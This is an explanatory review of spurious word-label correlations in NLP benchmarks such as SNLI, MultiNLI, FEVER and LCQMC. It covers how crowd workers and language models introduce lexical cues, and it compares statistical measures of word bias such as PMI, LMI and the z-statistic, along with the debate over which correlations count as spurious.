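# Spurious word-label correlations in NLP benchmarks: measuring word bias and separating unbiased from biased training data

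## What is a spurious word-label correlation, and how does it get into a dataset?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of artificial intelligence that deals with human language, train and test models on labelled datasets, which are collections of texts paired with the answers a model should give. In many of these datasets, a single word strongly predicts the label. The standard example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found that 2,368 of the SNLI training examples containing "nobody" are labelled "contradiction" and 13 have another label. The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so if a word were unrelated to the label, about a third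 of the examples containing it would be contradictions.

A word-label correlation exists when a label is more or less frequent among the examples that contain a word than in the dataset as a whole. The correlation is spurious if a model should not rely on it. For example, "Nobody is in the pool" contradicts "A boy is swimming in the pool" but follows from "The pool is empty", so a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears gets the second pair wrong. SNLI has almost no pairs like the second, so testing on it would rarely reveal the mistake. Researchers use the term word bias (or lexical bias) both for skewed counts in a dataset and for a trained model's reliance on those words, although skewed counts alone do not prove that a model relies on them.

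### Tasks, training and testing

Three tasks come up often in this research. In natural language inference (NLI), the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies their relationship as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In question matching, also called duplicate-question detection, it predicts whether two questions ask the same thing. In sentiment classification, it predicts whether a text, often a film review, is favourable or unfavourable.

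Most models in recent studies, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are pretrained, so they have already learned general patterns from a large body of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task until its outputs match the labels. The model can reduce its error on those examples by using any pattern that helps predict the label, and a word that nearly always appears with one label is an easy pattern to learn.

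Ordinary testing does not catch this because in-distribution test data come from the same collection process as the training data, so the same words go with the same labels and the shortcut still works. Out-of-distribution data come from somewhere else. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes in this category text from another genre, text altered to fool a model, and data built to break a known correlation. For question matching, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, trained models on LCQMC, a Chinese corpus of about 239,000 training pairs from a question-and-answer site. They tested in-distribution on LCQMC's own test set, and out-of-distribution on an adversarial set derived from search queries and on questions from a phone maker's dialogue app.

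### How SNLI's authors collected it

Earlier hand-labelled NLI sets had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 pairs by paying about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis.

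The labels are mostly correct. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a caption about a boy in one. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing which one the writer had intended, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five people agreed. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a dataset can have a problem even if no single example is wrong. The problem is in the mix of examples, which came from people who had to write three sentences quickly.

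An easy way to write an entailed sentence is to say less than the caption does. Gururangan and colleagues found that writers called a dog an animal and a guitar an instrument, described a beach as "outdoors", and replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Some writers seem to have just deleted words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

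A neutral hypothesis needs a detail that the caption neither confirms nor contradicts. Writers added modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives such as "favorite", and purposes. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one writer said she was doing it to help provide for her family. These details make neutral hypotheses long, with a median of nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

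*Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) describes how to write a contradiction by taking a caption in which someone is doing something and replacing that person with "nobody". Saying that the person is sleeping works nearly as well, because people in photos are usually doing something that a sleeper cannot do. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted two-word sequences in the training data and found "nobody is" 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, and "is sleeping" 3,737 times, in a contradiction 86% of the time. Mentions of cats are also associated with contradiction, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to the many dog photos in the source collection.

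The instructions probably contributed to some of these correlations. They gave one worked example, for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The model answers were "There are animals outdoors" for true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for false. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" are typical of neutral. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the example likely primed the writers, but they inferred this from the matching words and did not repeat the collection with a different example. Priming by the example also cannot explain why workers used negations such as "nobody" in contradictions, since the sample contradiction contains no negation.

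### How much the hypothesis gives away

"Nobody" occurs in fewer than one in 200 SNLI training examples, so on its own it could hardly change a model's score. To measure the combined effect of such cues, researchers train a hypothesis-only classifier, which receives the hypothesis without the premise. Because the label describes a relation between the two sentences, this classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which would be correct for 34.3% of the SNLI test set. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier that uses words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses alone, and it classified 67.0% of the test set correctly.

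They did the same with MultiNLI, a later dataset built with a similar protocol but with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. The classifier scored 53.9% on the test set from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set from different genres. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 35.4% and 35.2%. The more varied premises seem to have weakened the cues but not removed them.

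*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran a neural hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets. These figures are from the test sets, except for MultiNLI, which uses the same-genre development set.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 69.00% | 34.28% |
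| MultiNLI | Written by crowd workers | 55.52% | 35.45% |
| SPR | Templates filled from semantic-role data | 86.57% | 65.44% |
| SciTail | Converted from science exam answers | 66.56% | 60.04% |
| JOCI | Generated automatically | 62.61% | 57.26% |
| FN+ | Sentences with a word or phrase swapped | 61.11% | 57.48% |
| ADD-1 | Sentences with an adjective added or removed | 85.27% | 85.27% |
| SICK | Sentences rewritten by rule | 56.87% | 56.87% |
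| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun filled in | 49.95% | 49.95% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.40% | 42.40% |

The hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest gain by far was on SNLI, which fits the explanation that hurried writers introduce cues, but it also gained 21 points on SPR, which involved no writers. Poliak and colleagues found that SPR has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows the words can label without a premise. In FN+, the cue was grammar, because swapping in a bad paraphrase often produced an ungrammatical sentence, and those sentences were mostly not entailed. High hypothesis-only accuracy therefore shows that the hypothesis contains some cue, which need not be a word-label correlation.

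In SNLI, though, single words account for most of a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, trained two such classifiers on a third of the SNLI captions. One used only individual words and reached 64% accuracy, and the other, a fine-tuned BERT, reached 72%.

Román Jaimes repeated the test with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, and got 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. He argues that 61.6% should replace 33.3% as the baseline, because any accuracy between those figures likely comes from spurious correlations. That baseline is sensible for the dataset, but the experiment doesn't show that the two-sentence model relies on those correlations, since a model that has the premise might reach the same answers by comparing the sentences.

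It also matters who writes the hypotheses. *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) had 27 computer science students write hypotheses in Indonesian, following the MultiNLI protocol. The same habit appeared, with 2,319 of the 2,905 occurrences of *tidak* ("no" or "not") in contradictions. Five NLP specialists wrote a separate test set that deliberately covered a list of linguistic phenomena. The best hypothesis-only model scored 59.8% on the students' test set and 46.0% on the specialists'. Mahendra and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up may explain some of that drop, since the model trained only on the students' sentences and could not learn any habits of the specialists.

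### Correlations without crowd workers

A word can correlate with a label even in text that nobody wrote for the dataset. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "amazing" in film reviews. People mostly use the word when they liked the film, so it will correlate with the positive label in any fair sample of reviews, even though it can also appear in sarcasm or after "not". Researchers disagree on whether to call that correlation spurious. In LCQMC, a question-matching dataset built from real users' questions, Du and colleagues found the Chinese word for "handy" in 35 training examples, 33 of which have the same label. It is hard to see why that word should bear on whether two questions match.

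Collecting more data does not remove a spurious correlation if the collection process stays the same. Gardner and colleagues model a biased process as a person who draws examples from a balanced pool and throws some back. Suppose they throw back half of the negative reviews that contain "amazing" and draw again each time. Two thirds of the "amazing" reviews in the dataset will then be positive, whether the dataset has a thousand reviews or a million.

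### Machine-written data

Language models now write much of the data that crowd workers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak tested how this affects the cues to the label. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b almost the same instructions as the SNLI workers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 96% on GPT-4's, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

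The reason is repetition. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by putting the people in a swimming pool, and "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), the fuller version of the study, reports that "swimming" appears 16,281 times, with 92% of those uses in contradictions, or roughly one in three of all the contradictions GPT-4 wrote. Mistral often put people on a bench instead. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the machine-written sets, while on SNLI a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label.

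Otherwise, the word-label correlations in the models' sentences look much like those in the workers'. "Outdoors" marks entailment, "friends" marks neutral, and "sleeping" marks contradiction. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses even scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on human ones. The models' sentences share few words with the human sentences for the same captions, which is evidence against plain copying, though the models might have memorised SNLI. Some correlations came from the instructions. "Catch" marks neutral in Llama's data and "couch" marks contradiction in Mistral's, and both words appear in the worked example about the dogs.

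Cues of this sort keep turning up in datasets that people still use. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited fourteen benchmarks with a classifier that uses six simple measurements of an answer's negation, hedging, length and vocabulary, without the question. The classifier is scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. The two highest AUCs came from benchmarks in which a language model wrote the wrong answers. HaluEval QA reached 0.973, mostly because its wrong answers average 11.2 words and its right ones 2.3. MedHallu, a medical benchmark, reached 0.821, and length explains only part of that. HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, including the length cue. SNLI scored only 0.591, presumably because the six measurements leave out words like "sleeping" and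 "outdoors".

Some recent datasets report few artifacts, but the evidence is limited. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), which introduces a partly machine-generated dataset about implied meaning, gives a hypothesis-only accuracy similar to that of other NLI benchmarks and takes this as a sign of few artifacts. This is weak evidence because those benchmarks have artifacts too. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, has stronger evidence. With the premise removed, two 27-billion-parameter models scored between 21% and 29% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, where guessing would give about 33%. But the experiment prompted existing models and did not train a classifier on the dataset's own hypotheses. A model that has not been trained on the dataset has had no chance to learn its writers' habits, and without a premise it may simply answer "neutral" most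 of the time. A low score in that test rules out cues that the models had already learned elsewhere, such as "not" for contradiction, but the dataset could still contain cues of its own.

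## How is the link between a word and a label measured?

A hypothesis-only classifier can show that a dataset contains cues to the label, but it doesn't identify the words responsible. To find them, researchers count how often each word occurs with each label and turn the counts into a score. Common scores can rank the same words in very different orders, mainly because they treat rare words differently.

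### Conditional label frequency

The simplest score is the share of a word's examples that have a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

The link between a word and a label can be measured as the share of examples containing the word that have that label. Du and colleagues call this share the word's "biased degree". In SNLI, 2,368 of the 2,381 examples containing "nobody" are labeled contradiction, or 99.5%. In LCQMC, a Chinese question-matching dataset, Du and colleagues count a word as biased if it occurs in at least three training examples and at least 80% of those examples have the same label. By that rule, 15,866 of the 58,230 words are biased, or 27%.

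Rare words often get a high score by luck. LCQMC has two labels, and 58% of its training examples have label 1 (the questions match). If a word has nothing to do with the label and occurs in three examples, all three will have the same label 27% of the time. If it occurs in five, it will reach the 80% cutoff 41% of the time. Many of the 15,866 words could therefore have reached the cutoff by luck, but luck can't explain all of them. Since label 1 is more common, words that reach the cutoff by luck should mostly be biased towards it, yet Du and colleagues found 11,145 words biased towards label 0 and only 4,721 towards label 1.

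A word with a high share also doesn't necessarily matter much, because a word that occurs ten times can affect at most ten examples. Poliak and colleagues sort words by how often they occur, since frequency is probably a better indicator of a word's effect on accuracy. Proebsting and Poliak do the same after dropping every word with a share below 80%. In the one-third of SNLI they used, the most frequent word to pass that cutoff for entailment is "Humans", with 128 occurrences, and the tenth is "consuming", with 10. "Outdoors" is missing from their top ten, presumably because its share is below 80%. A strict cutoff like this excludes common words with moderate skews, even though they may help a classifier more than rare words with extreme skews.

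### Pointwise and local mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a label's share among a word's examples with its share in the whole dataset:

PMI(word, label) = log( p(label | word) / p(label) )

PMI is zero if the label is equally common with and without the word, and positive if it is more common with the word. With natural logarithms, "nobody" and contradiction have a PMI of log(0.995 / 0.333), or 1.09. The maximum with three equally common labels is log 3, or 1.10, and any word that occurs only once reaches it. Gardner and colleagues point out that if the labels are balanced, PMI ranks words in the same order as conditional label frequency. It therefore has the same problem with rare words.

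Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing, which means adding a constant, in their case 100, to each word-label count before calculating the score. "Nobody" then has 2,468 contradictions out of 2,681, and its PMI barely falls, to 1.02. A word seen once has 101 out of 301, and its PMI drops to about 0.01. Choosing the constant takes judgement, because 100 suits a dataset with half a million examples but would push the scores of nearly all words close to zero in one with a few thousand.

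*FEVEROUS* (2021), a fact-checking dataset with evidence from text and tables, used normalised PMI, which divides PMI by −log p(word, label) so that it runs from −1 to 1. It found no strong link between the words of a claim and its verdict. A classifier given only the claims reached 58% accuracy, only slightly better than the 56% from always choosing the most common verdict.

Local mutual information (LMI) handles rare words by multiplying PMI by how common the combination of word and label is:

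LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log( p(label | word) / p(label) )

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, applied LMI to FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset. Each FEVER claim comes with evidence that supports it, refutes it or doesn't settle the matter. BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claims alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The two-word sequences with the highest LMI for refuted claims were "did not", "yet to" and "does not", and most of the top ten were similarly negative. They attribute this to the way annotators altered original claims to make false ones.

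The weighting can also favour common words too much. "To be" ranks eighth on the FEVER list, above "unable to", although only 50% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". *FaVIQ* (2021), which presents a fact-checking dataset built from questions that people asked, lists "is a", "of the" and "in the" among the top sequences for supported claims in FEVER.

Román Jaimes found the same thing in SNLI, where LMI ranks "in the" as the strongest two-word cue for contradiction and "nobody is" only sixth. He replaced the frequency in the formula with its logarithm and called the result log-frequency LMI, which ranks "nobody is" first. Each of its top 15 sequences occurs in contradictions at least 83% of the time.

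The correlation between "in the" and contradiction is real, although he describes the phrase's high rank as noise. The phrase occurs 33,127 times, and 42% of those occurrences are in contradictions, about 2,900 more than a third would be. "Nobody is" occurs in contradictions about 1,200 more times than a third of its total. LMI is reasonable for finding cues that appear in many examples, and the logarithmic version is better for finding cues that almost determine the label.

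### The z-statistic

None of these scores shows whether a skew could be due to chance. Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test for that. They start from the share a label would have if the word carried no information, and calculate how far the observed share is from it:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the expected share and n is the number of times the word occurs. The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and expected shares that chance alone would produce. It shrinks as n grows, so a small skew in a common word can give as large a value as a large skew in a rare one.

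For "nobody", the observed share p̂ is 0.9945, the expected share p₀ is 1/3, and n is 2,381. The standard error is √(0.2222 / 2,381), or 0.00966. p̂ exceeds p₀ by 0.6612, so z is 0.6612 / 0.00966, or about 68.

Suppose instead that a word occurs five times in a dataset with two equally common labels, always with the same label. Its z is 0.5 / √(0.25 / 5), or 2.2. Finally, suppose a word occurs 20,000 times in a dataset with three equally common labels, and 36% of those occurrences have the same label. That is less than three percentage points above a third, but the standard error is only 0.0033, so z is 8.

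The table shows each score for three words in a dataset with three equally common labels. The LMI row leaves out the division by dataset size, which doesn't change the words' ranking.

| Score | "Nobody" (2,368 of 2,381) | Rare word (5 of 5) | Common word (7,200 of 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional label frequency | 99.5% | 100% | 36% |
| PMI | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| PMI with 100 added to each count | 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
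| LMI | 2,589 | 5.5 | 554 |
| Log-frequency LMI | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| z-statistic | 68 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

The rare word ranks first by conditional frequency and plain PMI, but with smoothing, LMI or the z-statistic it ranks below a common word that barely predicts any label. Its z is 3.2 with three labels, compared with 2.2 with two, because getting the same label five times out of five is more surprising when there are more labels.

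### Testing thousands of words at once

A z of 2.2 is weak evidence of a link when a whole vocabulary is tested. An uninformative word would score that high slightly more than 1% of the time, and the SNLI vocabulary has about 28,000 words. Even if none of them were related to the label, a test with a 1% error rate would flag about 280.

Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. They test each word at a significance level of 0.01 / 28,000, or about one in 2.8 million, which corresponds to a z of about 5. This keeps the chance of flagging even one uninformative word at or below 1%.

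Rare words cannot reach a high z-score, even if they predict the label perfectly. A word that always occurs with the same label needs 13 occurrences to reach a z-score of 5 when there are three labels, and 25 when there are two. A low z-score therefore doesn't show that a word is unbiased, since the word may occur too rarely to tell.

Very common words can get high z-statistics even when their correlation with a label is weak. The invented word with a 36% share passes easily, although someone who guessed the label from it would be right 36% of the time instead of 33%. Serrano and colleagues used z-statistics to choose the 50 most biased words for each label, but first removed stop words (very common words such as "the") because their frequency tends to give them high scores. The z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation, not the strength of the correlation itself,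 so it is best read alongside the conditional label frequency.

The formula also makes two assumptions that text data can break. First, it relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for rare words. With two equally likely labels, the probability of getting a chosen label five times out of five is 1/32, or about 3%, but the corresponding z of 2.2 implies a little over 1%. Second, the test treats every occurrence as an independent draw. In SNLI, one worker who often used "nobody" could have supplied many of its occurrences, and Gardner and colleagues count a word twice if it appears twice in the same example. Both problems can make the evidence look stronger than it is. They might account for a z of 6, though not plausibly for a z of 68.

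### Choosing the expected share

The result also depends on the value of p₀. SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so 1/3 is a natural choice for p₀. In LCQMC, 138,574 of the 238,766 training examples have label 1, so p₀ could be 50%, as in a balanced dataset, or 58%, as in the actual dataset.

The Chinese word for "handy", which has label 1 in 33 of its 35 examples, has a z of 5.2 if p₀ is 50% and 4.3 if p₀ is 58%. With a Bonferroni correction for 58,230 words, the threshold is about 5.1, so the word counts as biased if p₀ is 50% but not if it is 58%.

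The difference is larger for common words. In LCQMC, 58% of examples have label 1, so a word that occurs 2,000 times and has label 1 in 58% of them gives no extra information about the label. With p₀ at 50%, it still gets a z of 7.2. To find words whose label distribution differs from that of the dataset as a whole, p₀ should be the label's actual share. With a balanced p₀, z also reflects the overall label imbalance of the dataset. Whether a balanced p₀ is the right standard is part of the dispute over which correlations are spurious.

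### Why larger datasets show more bias

Gardner and colleagues' model of annotators who throw some examples back also shows how a small habit becomes detectable as a dataset grows. Suppose the balanced pool has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews containing "amazing", and people throw back a fraction r of the negative ones. That leaves 500 positive reviews and 500 × (1 − r) negative ones, so the positive share is

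500 / (500 + 500 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

People then draw replacements from the same pool and throw reviews back in the same way, so this share does not change. If they throw nothing back, r is 0 and the share is one half. If they throw back every negative review with the word, r is 1 and every remaining review with the word is positive.

The share in an actual dataset will vary around this value. The variance of a proportion p is p(1 − p) / n, which here equals (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n). Gardner and colleagues print the fraction (1 − r) / (2 − r)² with an extra square, which appears to be a slip. This doesn't affect their argument, because the variance is inversely proportional to n either way, and the test calculates the standard error from p₀.

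Substituting 1 / (2 − r) for the positive share in the formula for z, with p₀ at one half, gives an expected z of √n × r / (2 − r). If people discard a fifth of the negative reviews, r is 0.2, the positive share is 55.6% and the expected z is √n / 9. A word with 500 occurrences would then have an expected z of about 2.5, well short of the threshold. It would need 2,025 occurrences to reach an expected z of 5, and with 20,000 it would reach almost 16. Reaching 5 takes only 225 occurrences if people discard half of the negative reviews, but about 38,000 if they discard 5%.

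The expected skew is the same at any dataset size, but the evidence for it grows with more data. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their SNLI analysis on a random 24% of the training data, far fewer words passed the test. This matches the formula, since keeping 24% of a word's occurrences roughly halves its z, for example from 8 to about 4. The number of flagged words therefore depends partly on dataset size, and it is a fair way to compare two datasets only if they are about equally large.

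Gardner and colleagues present the model as an approximation of the outcome of human bias and do not claim that people write data this way. The model helps explain when hiring more annotators would reduce the bias. If different people avoid different combinations of words and labels, their habits should partly cancel out, but a habit they share, perhaps because they all read the same instructions, stays in the data however many people take part.

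### What the test found

In the full SNLI data, Gardner and colleagues found that a very large number of words pass the Bonferroni threshold, many more than a PMI cutoff would suggest. Well-known cues such as "nobody" and "sleeping" are only the most extreme of these words. The two words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the purpose clauses that workers added to write neutral sentences. The word with the highest z for entailment is "there", which is also the first word of the sample entailment in the workers' instructions.

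These counts include words from both the premise and the hypothesis. Since workers wrote one hypothesis for each label for every caption, a word in the premise should occur about equally often with all three labels. Including premises probably makes many words look less skewed than they are in the hypotheses alone.

Gardner and colleagues also tried the test on a grammatical task. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun. They counted how often each combination of verb and preposition went with each answer in a collection of English web text, and many combinations came out above or near the threshold. Some are strongly skewed because of English grammar. For example, a phrase with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have". Detecting a correlation with this test therefore doesn't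 show that a model should ignore it.

In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) used the test to check their new dataset of about 5,000 statements linking two everyday events, which experts judged plausible or implausible. Only about 22% are plausible, so they set p₀ to each label's actual share. They ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences and applied a Bonferroni correction for all 3,852 words. The test flagged 83 words, or about 2%, and they concluded that these were too infrequent to affect the dataset's quality much.

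That conclusion may be right, but the test could only have found large skews in a dataset this small. After the correction, the threshold is a z-score of about 4.6. A word with 100 occurrences would reach it for the plausible label only if at least 41% of its statements were plausible, nearly double the normal share. A word that occurred only in implausible statements would need about 75 occurrences to reach it, because 78% of all statements are implausible. The result rules out strong cues among common words but provides little evidence about the rest of the vocabulary.

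### Adding effect size and replication

Later methods are meant to separate the size of a correlation from the evidence for it. Serrano and colleagues measure a word's "label balance", which is the average gap between each label's share among the word's examples and that label's share in the dataset. For "nobody" in SNLI this is 0.44, almost the maximum, and for the invented word with a 36% share it is 0.02. They summarize a whole dataset in one figure with a similar average over all words that occur at least 100 times.

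Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, calculate a "cueness" score from the skew of the labels among training examples with a given feature, and reduce it if the skew in the test data is different. This reduction makes sense for judging a benchmark, because a cue can raise test scores only if it also works in the test set. In MultiNLI, the top five cues were "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "anything".

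However, the score does not account for chance, except that a feature must occur at least five times. In QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the top cues included "dioxide", "denver" and "newcastle". Their scores correspond to appearing with one of the two labels roughly 70% of the time. When a dataset has thousands of words that each occur a few dozen times, some can easily reach that percentage by chance.

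*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose patterns that might be cues. The model reads training examples without their labels and writes each pattern as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any example. Fisher's exact test then checks whether each pattern is associated with each label. It calculates probabilities directly from the counts, so it also works for rare patterns. Instead of Bonferroni, *UNMASK* uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged patterns. This is less strict than limiting the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses fewer real correlations.

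A pattern must also reach a minimum odds ratio, which compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. "Never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in MultiNLI. By the same calculation, "nobody" in SNLI has an odds ratio of about 370, while the invented 36% word has only 1.1 and would fail any reasonable minimum. Finally, the correlation must appear again in examples that were not used to find it.

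These steps fix the main weaknesses of a plain z-test, but the search is less complete because it covers only patterns that the language model generates. The discovery stage also used just 5,000 examples per task, so a word as common as "nobody" is in SNLI would occur only about 22 times.

### Cues that single-word counts miss

All the word-by-word scores measure each word separately, so they can count one cue twice. In GPT-4's version of SNLI, for example, "swimming" and "pool" are mostly the same cue for contradiction, because GPT-4 so often wrote "swimming in a pool", but the scores count them as two strong cues.

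Single-word scores can also miss a cue completely. Suppose "red" and "ball" occur together in 50 examples, all positive, and each occurs without the other in 50 more, all negative. Each word then has a positive share of 50% and a z of zero, although the two together predict the label perfectly. Counting two-word sequences, as Schuster and colleagues and Román Jaimes did, catches such cases if the words are next to each other. But there are many more sequences than words, and each occurs less often, so there is less evidence for each and the correction for multiple tests is stricter.

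Other cues aren't words, such as the length of the hypothesis in SNLI. In FEVEROUS, the claim's words were weak predictors of the label, but evidence from the very top of a page was somewhat more likely to support the claim, with a normalised PMI of 0.14.

Overlap between the two sentences is even harder to detect from word counts, because it depends on both sentences. Huang and Zhu tested a dataset of arguments whose creators had balanced it against spurious cues. They checked individual words, negation, sentiment, tense, names and typing errors, and found no link to the label. The only remaining cue was whether the two texts shared a word, and it was weak.

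The z-statistic works for any feature that an example either has or lacks. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) calculated it for words, two-word sequences, hypothesis length, the overlap between the two sentences and the ratio of their lengths. They also used the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT as a feature, such as "BERT predicts contradiction". This feature can capture combinations of words that nobody thought to list, but a high z-statistic for it doesn't show which words BERT used.

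## Is every link between a word and a label spurious?

Counting can show that a word is correlated with a label, but not whether a model should use that correlation. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language understanding task. Three papers from 2022 dispute this, each for a different reason. Which position a researcher accepts affects which words they would try to debias.

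### The competency claim

In what Gardner and colleagues call a competency problem, all labels are equally likely given any single word:

p(label | word) = 1 / (number of labels), for every word

Researchers who consider every word-label correlation spurious assume that a sentence's meaning comes from how its words combine, and that each word alone reveals little about that meaning. If so, a model that learns single-word correlations has learned something about the people who wrote the data rather than about how language works.

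They accept that a system built to sort film reviews should use the link between "amazing" and praise. Their claim is about a different goal, finding out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. A competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. If most reviews containing "amazing" are positive, a test made of such reviews can't distinguish this reader from a program that looks for the word.

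The argument is strongest for test data. Gardner and colleagues are more tentative about training data, writing that researchers need balanced data to evaluate systems and "(presumably)" to train them. A model might learn from skewed data how "not" changes the meaning of "amazing", and then pass a balanced test.

They also qualify the claim. They admit that what counts as a "simple feature" is somewhat arbitrary, although they consider words an uncontroversial choice. In their grammatical test, they do not count the skew of "have" with "of" as an artifact.

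### Pizza, sushi and "not"

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines the claim with a toy grammar that generates short restaurant reviews. Eisenstein first relaxes the definition, so that a word is uninformative if the examples containing it have the same label shares as the whole dataset, even if the labels are not equally common. This is a reason to use each label's actual share of the dataset as the expected share in a z-test.

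Each sentence in the grammar has a food, a linking phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. The linking phrase and the adjective together determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect on it. However, a number α, between −1 and 1, sets how often each food appears with each sentiment:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α) / 4 | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α) / 4 | (1 + α) / 4 |

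If α is 0.6, positive sentences about pizza make up 40% of all sentences and negative ones make up 10%. So 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, and "pizza" predicts the label well. But "the pizza was delicious" stays positive if "sushi" replaces "pizza". If the next group of reviewers disliked pizza and α fell to −0.6, a model that had learned to predict a positive label from "pizza" would be right about only 20% of the pizza sentences.

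Negation works differently. In the grammar, a positive sentence is either direct ("was delicious") or a negated criticism ("wasn't disappointing"), and a negative sentence is either direct ("was disappointing") or a negated compliment ("wasn't delicious"). The shares of positive and negative sentences that are direct are β₊ and β₋, respectively.

Suppose that β₊ is 0.95 and β₋ is 0.8. Then 100 positive sentences will include 95 of the "was delicious" kind and 5 of the "wasn't disappointing" kind, while 100 negative sentences will include 80 of the "was disappointing" kind and 20 of the "wasn't delicious" kind. A word like "delicious" appears in 115 sentences, of which 95 (83%) are positive, and a negation appears in 25, of which 20 (80%) are negative. These correlations arise without any carelessness by annotators, because the reviewers usually say what they mean directly and negate compliments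 more often than criticisms.

Negation is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both hold only if β₊ and β₋ are one half, which means people would write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Neither "not" nor "delicious" would then predict the label, although adding or removing "not", or swapping the adjective for its opposite, would still reverse the sentiment of every sentence.

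A larger grammar would need more such coincidences, so Eisenstein concludes that text in which no word predicts the label must be extremely rare. A word-label correlation is therefore not, on its own, evidence of faulty data collection. This doesn't refute the case for building balanced tests, since Gardner and colleagues never expected ordinary text to be balanced.

### Counterfactual invariance

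The sentiment of a review in the toy grammar is counterfactually invariant to the food, meaning that changing the food would leave the sentiment as it was. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the idea as a requirement for models. They noticed that people tend to call a correlation spurious when a model depends on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, such as the gender of a sentence's subject in sentiment classification. The formal requirement is:

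f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here f is the model and X(z) is the text as it would have been if some attribute, such as the food, had taken the value z. The model must give the same prediction for every z.

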